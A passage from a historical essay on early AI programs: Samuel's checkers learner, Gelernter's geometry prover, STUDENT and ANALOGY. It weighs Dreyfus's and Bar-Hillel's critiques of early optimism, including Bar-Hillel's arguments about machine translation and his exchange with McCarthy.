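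He also observed that masters who had beaten the program asked searching questions about how it worked, while good players who had failed to win were usually in awe of it and did not try to understand it.

### What eight more years of work added

Between the two papers, Samuel greatly improved the search. The most important change was alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose the program has already found a move that guarantees a score of +2. It then considers a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that limits the score to +1. The program can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they could only lower that move's score further or leave it unchanged.

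The saving depends on examining good moves first. Samuel calculated that with eight moves at every turn and the best possible order, the program could look ten moves ahead by evaluating about 66,000 positions, which took about five minutes. Without pruning, it would have needed to evaluate about a billion, taking more than 1,000 hours. Real games offer fewer choices because a player who can capture must do so, and pruning reduced the effective number of moves at each turn from about six to 2.6. Even with that reduction, looking five moves further multiplies the work by about 119.

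Samuel also changed the program to learn from recorded games by masters, comparing the move it would have chosen with the one the master played. It could consider 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, compared with about one when playing. He also replaced the weighted sum with signature tables, which list a value for each combination of several features. A table can give control of the centre a lot of weight when a player's back row is secure and very little when it is not, whereas a weighted sum adds the same amount whatever else is on the board.

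To compare the two ways of scoring, he counted the available moves that the program rated below the master's move and those it rated equal or higher. He subtracted the second count from the first and divided the result by the total. A score of +1 would mean that the program always ranked the master's move first, and 0 that the two counts were equal. The program mostly looked only one move ahead during these tests, so they measure its scoring of positions rather than its search.

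| Book moves studied | Signature tables | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 10,762 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 50,294 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 106,477 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 183,877 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The table shows how extrapolation can go wrong. The weighted sum reached 0.26 after about 50,000 moves and gained nothing from the next 130,000, though somebody who had seen only the first 10,000 might have expected it to keep improving for a long time. The signature tables did clearly better, so a new method raised the ceiling when more practice with the old one had not. But their curve flattened too, and like the weighted sum, they made most of their progress in the first 10,000 moves.

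Even the tables could use only the features Samuel had given them. He had consulted some of the best checkers players in the world and found that they were "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words", or at least in words that he could turn into a program. Several masters complained that the program had no lasting strategy and treated every position as a new problem. Samuel tried to give it a strategy by doubling the importance of whichever groups of features mattered most at the start of a search. The results disappointed him, and he gave up for the time being.

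### How the geometry prover used a diagram

Herbert Gelernter's program worked backward from the theorem to subgoals, as the Logic Theorist had done, and it too had to choose among many of them. To prove that two lengths are equal, for instance, it could look for two congruent triangles (triangles of the same size and shape) in which those lengths are corresponding sides. Any figure with a few lines contains many pairs of triangles, most of which don't lead to a proof.

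A student with the same problem glances at the figure and ignores the pairs that look nothing like each other. Gelernter gave his program the statement of the theorem and a diagram in the form of a list of coordinates. The program similarly discarded any subgoal that was false in the diagram.

An example task is to prove that AE equals EC in a parallelogram ABCD whose diagonals cross at E. If the corners are A (0, 0), B (4, 0), C (5, 2) and D (1, 2), then E is at (2.5, 1).

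- The length AE is a side of two triangles, AEB and AED. The length EC is also a side of two, CEB and CED.
- This makes four pairs of triangles. In each pair there are two ways of matching the corners so that AE corresponds to EC, which gives eight possible subgoals.
- To test whether AEB is congruent to CEB, the program can compare AB with CB. In the diagram AB is 4 units long and CB is about 2.2, so it rejects the subgoal.
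- Only two of the eight pass. One says that AEB is congruent to CED, and the other that AED is congruent to CEB. Each of them leads to a short proof.

The test is safe because the diagram satisfies everything the theorem assumes, so anything that follows from those assumptions must be true in it. A subgoal that is false in the diagram therefore cannot have a proof. In this respect the test was better than the Logic Theorist's similarity test, which sometimes rejected a match that would have worked.

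A false subgoal can still pass the check against the diagram. If someone happens to draw the parallelogram with four equal sides, AB and CB have the same length, and the false subgoal about AEB and CEB passes. The program will then waste time trying to prove something that is not true of parallelograms in general. But it cannot produce a false proof, because it still has to derive each step from the axioms and earlier theorems.

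The usual estimate is that each stage of a proof would have produced about 1,000 subgoals without the diagram, and that about five remained after checking them against it. Over two stages, that means 25 subgoals to consider instead of a million. These are round figures, and they leave out the time spent checking the diagram. If they are even roughly right, the program could prove school theorems with the diagram but hardly anything without it. The number of subgoals still grew fivefold at each stage, so the diagram delayed the combinatorial explosion but did not prevent it.

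By 1960 the program's makers had on file more than 50 of its proofs, for problems taken from high school textbooks and final examinations. They thought the average student would find some of these problems quite difficult, and doubted that any but the brightest could have solved the harder ones with the same concepts and previously proved theorems as the program. This comparison is narrower than it sounds, because a student given only a list of definitions and theorems lacks the practice and worked examples that students normally rely on, while a program makes full use of such a list straight away.

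### The "new" proof of an old theorem

The program's most famous proof showed that an isosceles triangle, which has two equal sides, also has two equal angles. This theorem has been known since the Middle Ages as the *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses. The usual school proof adds a line from the top of the triangle to the base and shows that the two smaller triangles are congruent. The program instead compared the triangle with its own mirror image, without adding a line.

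Call the triangle ABC, with AB equal to AC. The goal is to show that the angle at B equals the angle at C.

1. Two angles are equal if they are corresponding angles of congruent triangles, so the program needs a pair of congruent triangles, one with an angle at B and one with an angle at C.
2. There is only one triangle in the figure. But the program can match it with itself in reverse order, so that A corresponds to A, B to C, and C to B. The subgoal is to show that ABC is congruent to ACB.
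3. AB in the first triangle corresponds to AC in the second, and the theorem assumes that these are equal.
4. AC in the first corresponds to AB in the second, and these are equal by the same assumption.
5. The angle between the two sides is the angle at A in both cases, and it equals itself.
6. Two sides and the angle between them agree, so the triangles are congruent. The angle at B in the first corresponds to the angle at C in the second, and the proof is complete.

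This elegant argument delighted W. R. Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). In a review of *Computers and Thought*, he wrote that Gelernter's program had discovered a new proof, one that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". Dreyfus found that the proof goes back to Pappus, a Greek mathematician who worked around the year 300, and that the version with a perpendicular to the base was introduced only in the nineteenth century, presumably to help pupils. He contrasted Ashby's excitement with how old and trivial the proof was, and remarked that the important new theorem Simon had promised by 1967 was still a long way off.

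Dreyfus was right about Pappus, which refutes Ashby's claim. But he slightly overstated the theorem's triviality when he called it the first one proved in Euclidean geometry. It is the fifth proposition in Euclid's *Elements*, and Euclid's proof is awkward enough to have earned the theorem its nickname. Finding an old proof without being told about it also still counts as finding a proof, and a pupil who did so would deserve praise.

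How much credit the program deserves depends on how hard the proof was for it to find. People tend to miss the proof because they see one triangle and don't think to compare it with itself. For a program that identifies a triangle by listing its corners in order, ABC and ACB are two different lists. With a single triangle in the figure and no extra lines, there was almost nothing else to try. Ashby saw originality in what was probably a short search that led to a proof people seldom notice. Inferring a talent for mathematics from this result requires assuming that whatever is surprising when a person does it is difficult for a machine.

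### Number theory in three years

In a 1960 article, Gelernter recalled that three years earlier the dominant opinion had been that the geometry machine would not exist by then. Now, he wrote, "hardly an expert will contest the assertion" that in another three years machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory, the study of whole numbers.

This was one of the few forecasts of the period with a short enough deadline for Dreyfus to check by 1965. The date had passed and no such theorems had appeared, so he called the forecast "totally discredited". He presented the case as a small-scale example of early success followed by disappointment, a pattern he found throughout the field.

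Gelernter supported his forecast, which failed, by saying that experts had been too pessimistic about geometry and were now more hopeful. He did not say how a program would prove theorems about numbers. The experts' mistake about geometry was little evidence of how hard number theory is, although it was reasonable to trust their scepticism less afterwards. Their new confidence was not independent evidence either, since it presumably came largely from the same success in geometry.

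Moving from geometry to number theory also took away the program's main advantage, the diagram. A plane figure is finite, and a typical drawing of it exposes nearly all the false subgoals. Claims in number theory cover infinitely many numbers, and the closest substitute for a diagram is a set of examples. One such claim is that *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n* + 41 is always prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. This is true for every *n* from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 times 41. A program that tested its subgoals on the first 40 cases would have accepted this one and tried to prove it. Examples can still eliminate many bad ideas, but they do not show which true statement will help, and an interesting theorem may need an intermediate result that nobody has stated yet.

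### A general method and a special one

Gelernter's diagram was a model, meaning a particular case in which the assumptions hold. Reiter (1972), in *The Use of Models in Automatic Theorem-Proving*, took Gelernter's machine as the prototype of a theorem prover that consults a model, and generalised it to models of any kind. A program for another branch of mathematics could therefore use the same principle if somebody found a suitable model. But the large saving in geometry depended on how well a few coordinates serve as a model there, and the 50 proofs did not show how many other subjects would have such a convenient model.

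Samuel's method of correcting weights depended much less on its subject. The rule that a direct score should agree with the score found by looking ahead can be stated without reference to kings, captures or the board. In principle, it needs only a set of legal moves, some numerical features and a fixed indication of which direction is good. Samuel wrote that a simple scheme of this kind could be effective for problems that "tree-searching procedures" can handle. Later game-playing programs that learned from self-play largely confirmed this.

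Samuel's program has a better claim than Gelernter's to be a step toward something wider, because more of its success would carry over to a different task. That judgment depends on how the two programs work and can't be made from a list of games won or theorems proved. Samuel's program beat Nealey, but Gelernter's was at least as impressive to watch, and its proofs were correct.

Samuel's own assessment was cautious. In 1959 he distinguished his approach from building a general-purpose learning machine out of a randomly connected network, which he thought was far from practical. His own approach could succeed sooner, but a person would have to reprogram it for each new application. Much of that work was thinking of the right features, which was the part he most wanted the machine to take over. By 1967 nearly everything else about the program had improved, but Samuel wrote that getting it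 to generate its own features was as far in the future as it had seemed in 1959.

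## STUDENT and ANALOGY

Checkers and geometry have exact rules for legal moves and valid steps. Two programs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) dealt with material that looks much less tidy. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra word problems written in English, and Thomas Evans's ANALOGY answered picture puzzles from intelligence tests. Evans finished his doctoral thesis in 1963 and Bobrow in 1964. Marvin Minsky, who led the MIT group, supervised Bobrow and later became the best-known advocate of both programs.

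### How STUDENT turned English into algebra

In *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, Bobrow (1964) set out to build a program that could communicate with people in ordinary language within a restricted subject. Algebra was a suitable subject because equations were a known way to store the facts in a problem, and procedures for solving them already existed. High school textbooks supplied many examples in fairly simple English, and he could compare the program with people working on the same problems.

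In the program's best-known problem, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements he runs, and the number of advertisements he runs is 45. The question is how many customers he gets. STUDENT solves it as follows:

1. It puts some words into a standard form and labels others. "Twice" becomes "2 times", for example, and "square" and "per cent" get labels that mark them as arithmetic.
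2. It compares the text with fixed patterns and splits it into simple sentences, which Bobrow called kernel sentences. One pattern is "if", some words, a comma and a question. Another is two statements joined by a comma and "and". Here the result is two statements and a question.
3. In each statement it treats "is" as an equals sign. The words before the first "is" are "the number of customers Tom gets". They contain no arithmetic, so the program takes the whole phrase as the name of a variable, which can be called *C*.
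4. It divides the words after "is" wherever it finds arithmetic. "Of" means multiplication when it follows a number, as in "20 per cent of". Otherwise it is part of a name, as in "the number of advertisements he runs", which can be called *A*. The two statements become *C* = 2 × (0.2 × *A*)<sup>2</sup> and *A* = 45.
5. The question identifies *C* as the value to find. Since 20 per cent of 45 is 9, and 9 squared is 81, the answer is 162, which the program prints as an English sentence.

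The program uses no facts about customers or advertisements, so made-up nouns would have produced the same answer. It doesn't work out that "he" is Tom, because it only needs the phrase containing "he" to be the same both times. If Tom ran 46 advertisements, the equations would give 169.28 customers, and the program has no rule that the number of customers must be whole.

Some problems required facts that the text did not state. In one of Bobrow's examples, the distance from New York to Los Angeles is 3,000 miles, the average speed of a jet is 600 miles per hour, and the problem is to find how long the trip takes. STUDENT reported that its equations were insufficient, then found in a store of general facts that distance equals speed times time. It printed its assumption that "speed" in this formula meant the average speed of the jet plane, made similar assumptions about distance and time,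 and gave the answer as five hours.

In another example, the program was told that the sum of two numbers is 111 and that one of the numbers is consecutive to the other, and it had to find both. It could not use the problem's first sentence as written, because nothing connected "two numbers" with the later phrases "one of the numbers" and "the other number". It therefore tried a stored rewording, which replaced "two numbers" with "one of the numbers and the other number", and found 56 and 55. When such attempts failed, it could ask the user for more information.

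### What STUDENT could not read

STUDENT's rigid treatment of words solved Tom's problem but could easily go wrong elsewhere. In a passage Dreyfus quotes, Bobrow gave the example of "the number of times I went to the movies". A reader takes this as a single quantity, but STUDENT always treated "times" as multiplication, so it parsed the phrase as "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Given a problem in which this number was 4, the program would have an equation with two meaningless unknowns.

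Bobrow also said that a problem must always use the same phrase for the same variable. If Tom's problem had first mentioned the advertisements he runs and then given a figure for the notices he puts in the paper, the program would have missed the connection that a reader would make. Its model of meaning consisted of one relation, equality, and five arithmetic functions. Bobrow was proud of how much the program could do with so little, and said that it used as little knowledge of what words mean as the task allowed.

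Bobrow also defined "understands" carefully. He said that a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions based on the information in them. This defines understanding as behaviour within a limit that the programmer sets, and STUDENT meets the definition. He wrote that "we are far from" a program that could understand even a very large part of English.

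The thesis abstract is bolder. It describes STUDENT as "a first step toward natural language communication with computers" and says that further work on the proposed theory of meaning "should result in much more sophisticated systems". Dreyfus accurately quoted both statements as an instance of the first-step fallacy. The second matters more because it is an extrapolation. Anyone may call a program a first step out of modesty, but saying that further work should produce much better systems means claiming that the method will work on English outside algebra, where a sentence usually has no equation to check it against.

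### How ANALOGY chose an answer

Each ANALOGY problem consists of three figures, A, B and C, and five answer figures. The program has to pick the answer figure that is related to C as B is to A. In *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, Evans (1964) explains that a person first had to write out each drawing as a list of coordinates for its dots, lines and arcs. He thought a fairly simple program could have done this from a scanned image.

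The first half of ANALOGY divided each drawing into parts and calculated how they were related. To test whether one part was inside another, for instance, it drew a line from the first part to the edge of the picture and counted how often the line crossed the second. An odd number of crossings meant the first part was inside. The program also worked out which parts had the same shape, allowing for changes of size, rotations and some reflections.

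In the item Evans worked through in the paper, figure A is a dot above a triangle with a small rectangle inside it. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C is a dot above a larger shape with a Z inside it.

The second half of the program first turned the change from A to B into a rule: remove the dot, which was above the other two parts, and move the rectangle from inside the triangle to the left of it. The rule keeps two parts, removes one and adds none. The program then checked whether the change from C to each answer kept, removed and added the same numbers of parts.

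| Answer figure | What it contains | Change from C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dot above the larger shape, Z inside | Nothing removed | Rejected |
| 2 | Z to the left of the larger shape | Dot removed, Z moved | Kept |
| 3 | Z inside the larger shape | Dot removed, Z not moved | Kept |
| 4 | Dot above the larger shape | Z removed | Kept |
| 5 | Z alone | Two parts removed | Rejected |

The original rule referred to a triangle and a rectangle, so it fit none of the three remaining answers. For each answer, the program therefore generalised the rule by deleting details until it covered both the change from A to B and the change from C to that answer. The program could match the parts in two ways for each answer, which gave six weakened rules to compare.

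For answer 2, the best of these rules leaves out only the shapes of the two parts that stay. It still includes removing the dot above them and moving the inner part to the left of the outer one. For answer 3, the rule must also leave out the move to the left, because the Z has not moved. For answer 4, it can no longer specify that the part to remove is a dot above the others. ANALOGY scored each rule by how much detail it kept, using a formula that Evans called "rather crude", and chose answer 2. Everyone he had consulted also chose it.

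The procedure was more flexible than a stored list of answers. In another item, Evans replaced a large circle in the correct answer with a large square and ran the program again. The program chose the same answer figure using a different rule. Its first rule had removed the inner object, while the new one removed the outer object and enlarged the inner one. If the basic method failed, the program could substitute one relation for another, such as "left of" for "above", to connect a vertical arrangement with a horizontal one. Evans also reported a failure on a puzzle for which most people preferred answer 5 but ANALOGY chose answer 3.

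### The comparison with high school pupils

Evans took most of his items from tests set by the American Council on Education, which contained 30 such questions. Over several years, the median score of college-preparatory students ranged from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve between 15 and 20, and perhaps 25 after improvements he had planned. He called the comparison rough because he had not yet run the program on a complete test for which he had students' scores.

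Dreyfus wrote that ANALOGY did its task "as well as an average tenth grader", which was more generous than the evidence required. Evans had only estimated the program's performance, and the lower end of his estimate was below the ninth-grade median.

A high score would also have meant something different for the program than for a pupil. Colleges used such tests because they expected pupils who did well on them to do well at other things, such as reading a difficult book or following an argument. A pupil brings the same mind to all of these. ANALOGY was written for this type of question and couldn't attempt anything else on an entrance examination, so its score was not evidence about the abilities the test was designed to predict. One reason Evans gave for choosing these tests was the widespread belief, formed from experience with people, that solving such problems took considerable intelligence.

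### What Minsky claimed for the two programs

Minsky presented both programs to a wide audience in the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*, and two years later he included them in *Semantic Information Processing*, a collection he edited. Dreyfus quotes both publications at length. According to Dreyfus, Minsky wrote in the article that STUDENT "understands English", but the quotation has an ellipsis between the program's name and the verb, so Minsky may have qualified the claim. In the book, Minsky called STUDENT "a demonstration par excellence of the power of using meaning to solve linguistic problems".

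The meaning he had in mind was algebraic. When a sentence had more than one possible reading, he explained, STUDENT resolved some of the ambiguities by checking whether the equations were consistent as a whole. This is a real use of meaning, because grammar alone could not have resolved them, but the program used no other kind. Ross Quillian, who wrote another of the programs in the collection, described STUDENT's procedure as "almost entirely" syntactic, that is, dependent on the form of the words.

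Minsky also wrote that STUDENT had enormous "learning potential". After someone had told it that distance equals speed times time, he said, it could handle a large new portion of high school algebra, and he called this learning "too brilliant to be called so". The jet problem partly supports him, since one extra fact made it solvable. Dreyfus objected that the program could not use the formula twice in the same problem, because it could not determine which quantities belonged together. If someone drives for two hours at 30 miles per hour and then for three hours at 50, a pupil who understands the formula applies it to each part and adds 60 miles to 150. STUDENT would have had no way to match the speeds with the times. Textbook problems often compare two journeys, so the new portion of algebra was smaller than Minsky implied.

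His claim for ANALOGY went further, because it was about people. In the 1966 article, he wrote that he felt sure rules or procedures "of the same general character" were involved "in any kind of analogical reasoning". The program's success on one kind of puzzle cannot support such a general claim. Someone who compares an election to a horse race has to decide which of the countless facts about elections and horses matter, and ANALOGY never had to do this.

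Minsky also predicted in the article that programs able to improve themselves would start "a rapid evolutionary process". Dreyfus quoted this as part of a "riot of speculation" that Minsky had based on STUDENT. But he left out a sentence in which Minsky says that "the present programs are not quite smart enough for this purpose" and can improve only programs much simpler than themselves. The sentence appears in Scientific American's reprint, *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Dreyfus marked the gap with dots, but his readers would not know that Minsky had made this concession. The concession was small, since "not quite" suggests that little was missing. In an interview recorded many years later for the Web of Stories archive, Minsky said only that Bobrow's program was "fairly successful" at first-year high school algebra.

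### Dreyfus's objections

Minsky had suggested five questions to ask about each program in his collection, including why its problems had been selected and how it could be extended. Dreyfus asked them about STUDENT and concluded that the selection of problems explained its success. Ordinary English is hard for a machine because a word can have several meanings and the words in a sentence can group together in several ways. In an algebra problem, the pieces must form solvable equations, which removes most of this difficulty. STUDENT therefore worked by avoiding the part of the task that a program for general English would have to handle.

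Dreyfus called Bobrow's definition of "understands" straightforward, but he objected that Minsky had dropped the quotation marks, which turned a technical term for answering certain questions into a claim about understanding. He called STUDENT "a trick which says nothing either for or against the possibility of machine understanding". He denied that its successes were evidence that machines would one day understand English, but he did not treat its failures as proof that they never would.

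His case against ANALOGY was weaker. He accepted that the program was masterful and that Evans knew it would be of little value unless its techniques could be generalised. Citing the Harvard psychologist Rudolf Arnheim, he then argued that people solve such puzzles differently. Arnheim said that the machine starts from exact measurements, while a person pays little attention to them, notices placement, relative size and shape, and tries out several groupings until a simple arrangement suddenly stands out.

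ANALOGY started from coordinates but chose its answers by comparing rules. These rules described parts as inside, above or to the left of one another, which is close to what Arnheim says people notice. Even when it matched shapes, it first compared how their lines were connected and used this to decide which lengths to measure.

Arnheim's criticism about grouping was stronger. A person can look at overlapping lines and see a square, a triangle and a circle, but ANALOGY could separate overlapping shapes only if one of them appeared by itself in another figure of the same problem. Evans had pointed out this limitation himself and proposed that a later version look for the most plausible division of a drawing, for instance by preferring symmetrical parts.

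Dreyfus also accused Minsky and Evans of circular reasoning. He said they were optimistic because they believed that people solve analogies by applying rules, and that their only grounds for this belief were that it would justify their optimism. Minsky left himself open to this charge with the words "I feel sure." But Wang's fast logic program had shown that a method can be extended to new problems even if no person thinks that way. The prospects for extending ANALOGY therefore did not depend on Arnheim being right about how people solve analogies.

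A more serious objection, which Evans's paper supports, is that he chose the properties and relations that the first half of the program calculated. He included "inside", "above" and "left of" because he knew that test setters build their puzzles from them. The program never had to discover that position matters in these puzzles and line thickness does not. It searched skilfully among descriptions that already contained the answer, much as Samuel's program adjusted the weights of features that Samuel had supplied.

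### What might carry over

The best reply to these objections is that both programs contained parts that were not specific to their tasks. Evans kept the second half of ANALOGY "subject-matter free", meaning that it did not use the meanings of "inside" or "above". It received lists of parts and relations, and would have treated "employs" and "is married to" in the same way. If someone had described two families or two companies in this form, the program could in principle have looked for an analogy between them. Evans thought the program's chief value might be in suggesting how a larger problem solver could choose its methods by comparing the structure of a new problem with that of earlier ones. STUDENT's procedure for solving equations and its store of general facts were also independent of any single problem.

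As with Samuel's program, this was some reason to call the two programs steps toward something wider. But the general half of ANALOGY could work only after the specialised half had reduced a picture to a few relevant relations. Nobody had a program that could do the same for a family or a company, where deciding what is relevant is probably most of the task.

Bobrow listed STUDENT's limitations, and Evans warned that his plans for learning might prove very difficult. Even Minsky admitted in *Semantic Information Processing* that the programs worked best "when given exactly the necessary facts" and would "bog down inexorably" as their stores of information grew. He still maintained that their narrow range did not indicate a lack of progress toward generality, because they were "steps toward ways to handle knowledge". Dreyfus called this a new version of the first-step fallacy. If a program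 slows down as it is given more facts, adding facts is not obviously the way to make it general, so Minsky needed a reason to think the slowing could be overcome.

Dreyfus added that five years of further work had produced no more sophisticated theory of meaning than Bobrow's, and that Evans's proposed extensions had not appeared either. He overlooked, or did not count, CARPS, another MIT program, which followed STUDENT's overall plan. *Computer Solution of Calculus Word Problems* (Charniak, 1969) reports that CARPS solved 14 problems, most of them from standard textbooks and some slightly reworded. It could collect information about one object from several sentences, and it was better than STUDENT at recognising that two phrases, such as "conical pile" and "pile of sand", referred to the same thing. It also used some knowledge of the world to interpret sentences. In a problem about a filter,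 it took "altitude" to mean the altitude of the filter, because it had the information that the filter was a cone and that cones have altitudes.

CARPS was an advance on STUDENT, and it came from continuing with the same approach, as Bobrow had said it would. But CARPS was restricted to calculus problems about rates of change, and it could interpret "altitude" only because it had been given information about cones. Fourteen problems are too few to show how much more information it would have needed to interpret an ordinary page of English.

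## Bar-Hillel on the distance between doing something badly and doing it well

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel first saw the pattern he later warned about in machine translation research, years before STUDENT or CARPS existed. Researchers in that field could not restrict themselves to one type of problem, such as problems about cones, because a translator has to handle whatever the text contains. Bar-Hillel came to MIT in 1951 and organised the first conference on machine translation there a year later. According to Hutchins, a historian of the subject, MIT had hired him to study what computers might do with language in general, and he never wrote a translation program himself.

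### Quick gains and a large remaining gap

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that in 1952 the equivalent of about three people worked full-time on machine translation, at a cost of about $10,000 a year. By the end of 1958, the figures had risen to 200 to 250 people and three million dollars.

Early results explain some of this growth. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, recalled that by 1952 researchers had worked out by hand what a computer would produce if it only looked up each word of a Russian scientific text and printed the English equivalents. The output was crude, but an expert in the field could usually make good sense of it given enough time. Researchers then learned to handle idioms, fit dictionaries into small memories and work out some of the grammatical structure of sentences. In 1954 Georgetown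 University and IBM publicly demonstrated a working system with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of syntax, according to *Intelligence is not Artificial*. Bar-Hillel said the demonstration proved nothing to experts but turned machine translation into a contest for national prestige.

In his 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel wrote that this progress had convinced many sceptics and made many researchers feel that a working system was just around the corner. He called this feeling an illusion. The problems solved so far were "indeed many but just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

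Bar-Hillel blamed part of the illusion on a misleading way of counting. His *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), an appendix to the survey, considers a Russian sentence of 20 words, of which 12 or 13 have more than one possible English translation. Multiplying the choices gives a few tens of thousands of versions. If a program settles all but four of the ambiguous words, and each of those four still has three possible translations, 81 versions remain. If there were 40,000 versions at the start, the program has eliminated 99.8 per cent of them. But it has settled only about two-thirds of the ambiguous words, and the easy methods probably failed on the rest. Even this example was optimistic, since he estimated that no existing method could get below five or six ambiguous words without seriously endangering the quality of the translation.

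Bar-Hillel called the belief that most of the work was already done an example of the "80% fallacy", a term he took from a 1955 paper by Bull, Africa and Teichroew. He wrote that the last 20 per cent would take many times the effort spent on the first 80 per cent, rather than a quarter of it, and that a few per cent would always remain out of reach.

A bad machine translation could also waste more time than it saved. Bar-Hillel expected that in 1962 the United States or the Soviet Union would translate an entire scientific article by machine to impress the world, and he gave newspaper readers a rough calculation in advance. A human translator needs up to two hours for a page, and a machine needs about a minute. If 100 scientists read the page, and each spends 12 minutes on the machine's version instead of six on the human's, the machine saves about two hours of translation but adds ten hours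 of reading. One report had found that machine translations took four times as long to read as human ones, which would bring the extra reading time to 30 hours.

### "The box was in the pen"

To show what the hard problems were like, Bar-Hillel chose a sentence that any reader of English understands: "The box was in the pen." In the story around it, a small boy called John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. Assume that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. A translator into French can't use "plume" for both, so the program has to choose. The argument of his appendix runs roughly as follows:

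1. Readers choose the playpen at once, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.
2. Neither the grammar of the sentence nor the words around it supply this information, and no dictionary or translation program of the time supplied it either.
3. A programmer could add a special rule for this sentence, but the rule would fail on the next example, which would depend on some other fact.
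4. A machine that translated as well as a qualified person would therefore need an encyclopedia of everything readers know, as well as a dictionary.
5. Nobody knew how to provide one, so fully automatic translation of high quality was out of the question for the foreseeable future.

The second step contradicted one of the field's founding documents, a 1949 memorandum in which Warren Weaver argued that a word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, for whom people write articles and books, but that Weaver was wrong to extend it to machines. Nearby words can even mislead. A program that translates "pen" as "plume" because "inkstand" is in the same sentence will be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen".

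The third step needs more support than Bar-Hillel gave it, because one rule might cover many sentences. A program could store the usual size of every object and reject any reading that puts a larger thing inside a smaller one. This rule would handle both the toy box and the inkstand. But it would not help with "The ink was in the pen", because ink fits into either kind of pen. The program would also need to store the facts that people fill writing pens with ink and try to keep ink away from children. This case supports Bar-Hillel, though it doesn't show that the list of such rules is endless.

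His colleagues usually answered that someone should simply give the machine the necessary knowledge. Bar-Hillel called a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical" and said that the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. This example is weaker than it looks, because one stored fact and a little arithmetic produce all the others. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might be able to make such inferences. But a program that tried to make all of them after each sentence would never finish a page, and his better point was that nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make them when a person would.

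Bar-Hillel (1959) had already used the example in an earlier version of the argument. In reply, Margaret Masterman (1959) of the Cambridge Language Research Unit observed that he had constructed at least three sentences of this kind and could clearly construct many more, so she proposed to find out what they had in common and deal with that. She also defended a different goal, translation that was fully automatic but only "reasonably idiomatic". In *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, Nirenburg (1996) agreed with Bar-Hillel that nobody could complete a database of world knowledge, but thought that an incomplete one could still be useful. If Nirenburg was right, the fourth step requires too much, since human translators don't know everything either.

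How much the "pen" sentence proves depends on how often such sentences occur. Bar-Hillel said he had no idea, and that an entire scientific article might contain none. He thought occasional ones were enough to make his point, because the output would then need a post-editor, a person who checks and corrects it. But his standard in the survey was the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. By that standard, a machine that mistranslated one such sentence in a thousand pages might still do better than a person. The case against the machines of 1960 therefore rested more on the five or six unsettled words in an average sentence than on the famous example. Bar-Hillel nonetheless claimed to have almost fully demonstrated that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". His argument supports the first half of that claim much better than the second.

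### The exchange with McCarthy

Bar-Hillel had made similar objections to an artificial intelligence project in 1958, at a conference on the mechanisation of thought in Teddington, England. John McCarthy, an American computer scientist, presented a plan for the advice taker, a program that would reason about everyday situations by deducing sentences from other sentences. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) says that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. People would be able to improve such a program just by telling it things, without knowing how it worked.

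McCarthy's example was a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. The program starts with sentences such as these:

- The man is at the desk, the desk is at home, and the car is at home.
- The home and the airport are both in the county.
- If one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third.
- People can walk between places in the home and drive between places in the county.

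The program is supposed to deduce from these and some general rules about actions and goals that the man should walk to the car, as the first part of a plan to drive to the airport. McCarthy had not yet written the program or fully worked out how it would find the right sentences in its memory.

Bar-Hillel opened the discussion by assigning the paper to the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed. He said that the relation "at" did not work as McCarthy claimed, because if it means "close to", A can be close to B and B close to C without A being close to C. He also denied that the conclusion followed. The man might find it cheaper to call a taxi, or might cancel his flight, and the example left out the time of the flight. He thought the decisive question was how a machine with countless millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few it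 needed, which McCarthy had put off to another paper. He thought a sound version of the argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex. The gap between the programme and its execution was so great that he doubted "that even the first step in bridging this gap has already been taken".

McCarthy answered that "at" was only his label for the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it, which settles the first objection. He said he had cared which premises were in memory because nobody remembers a separate sentence for every pair of places a person can drive between. A county with *n* places has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so 100 places would need 4,950 sentences, and giving the program the one it needed would have been cheating. On taxis and flight times, he said he had wanted an example for thinking about kinds of reasoning, not a practical travel plan.

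McCarthy then stated precisely where the two men disagreed. He thought the simple example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make it easy to increase the complexity. Bar-Hillel expected most of the difficulty to come with the complexity. McCarthy had no program, so he did not make the mistake of arguing from a program's success, and he had told the audience that people might not realise how far off the final goal was. But he gave no reason to think that the simple example contained the main difficulties. If the main difficulty is choosing among millions of facts, an example with 16 premises that a person has already selected leaves it out.

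The forum post *A historical anecdote from 1958, because I like history of computing* quotes a history of the conference on how Bar-Hillel summed up his argument. He did not think any program could divide all the facts in the universe into those relevant to a given problem and those not. This objection to machines applies equally to people, who can't do that either. Readers of the toy box story think of the size of pens without first ruling out everything else they know, but neither Bar-Hillel nor McCarthy could say how.

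### Two claims about distance

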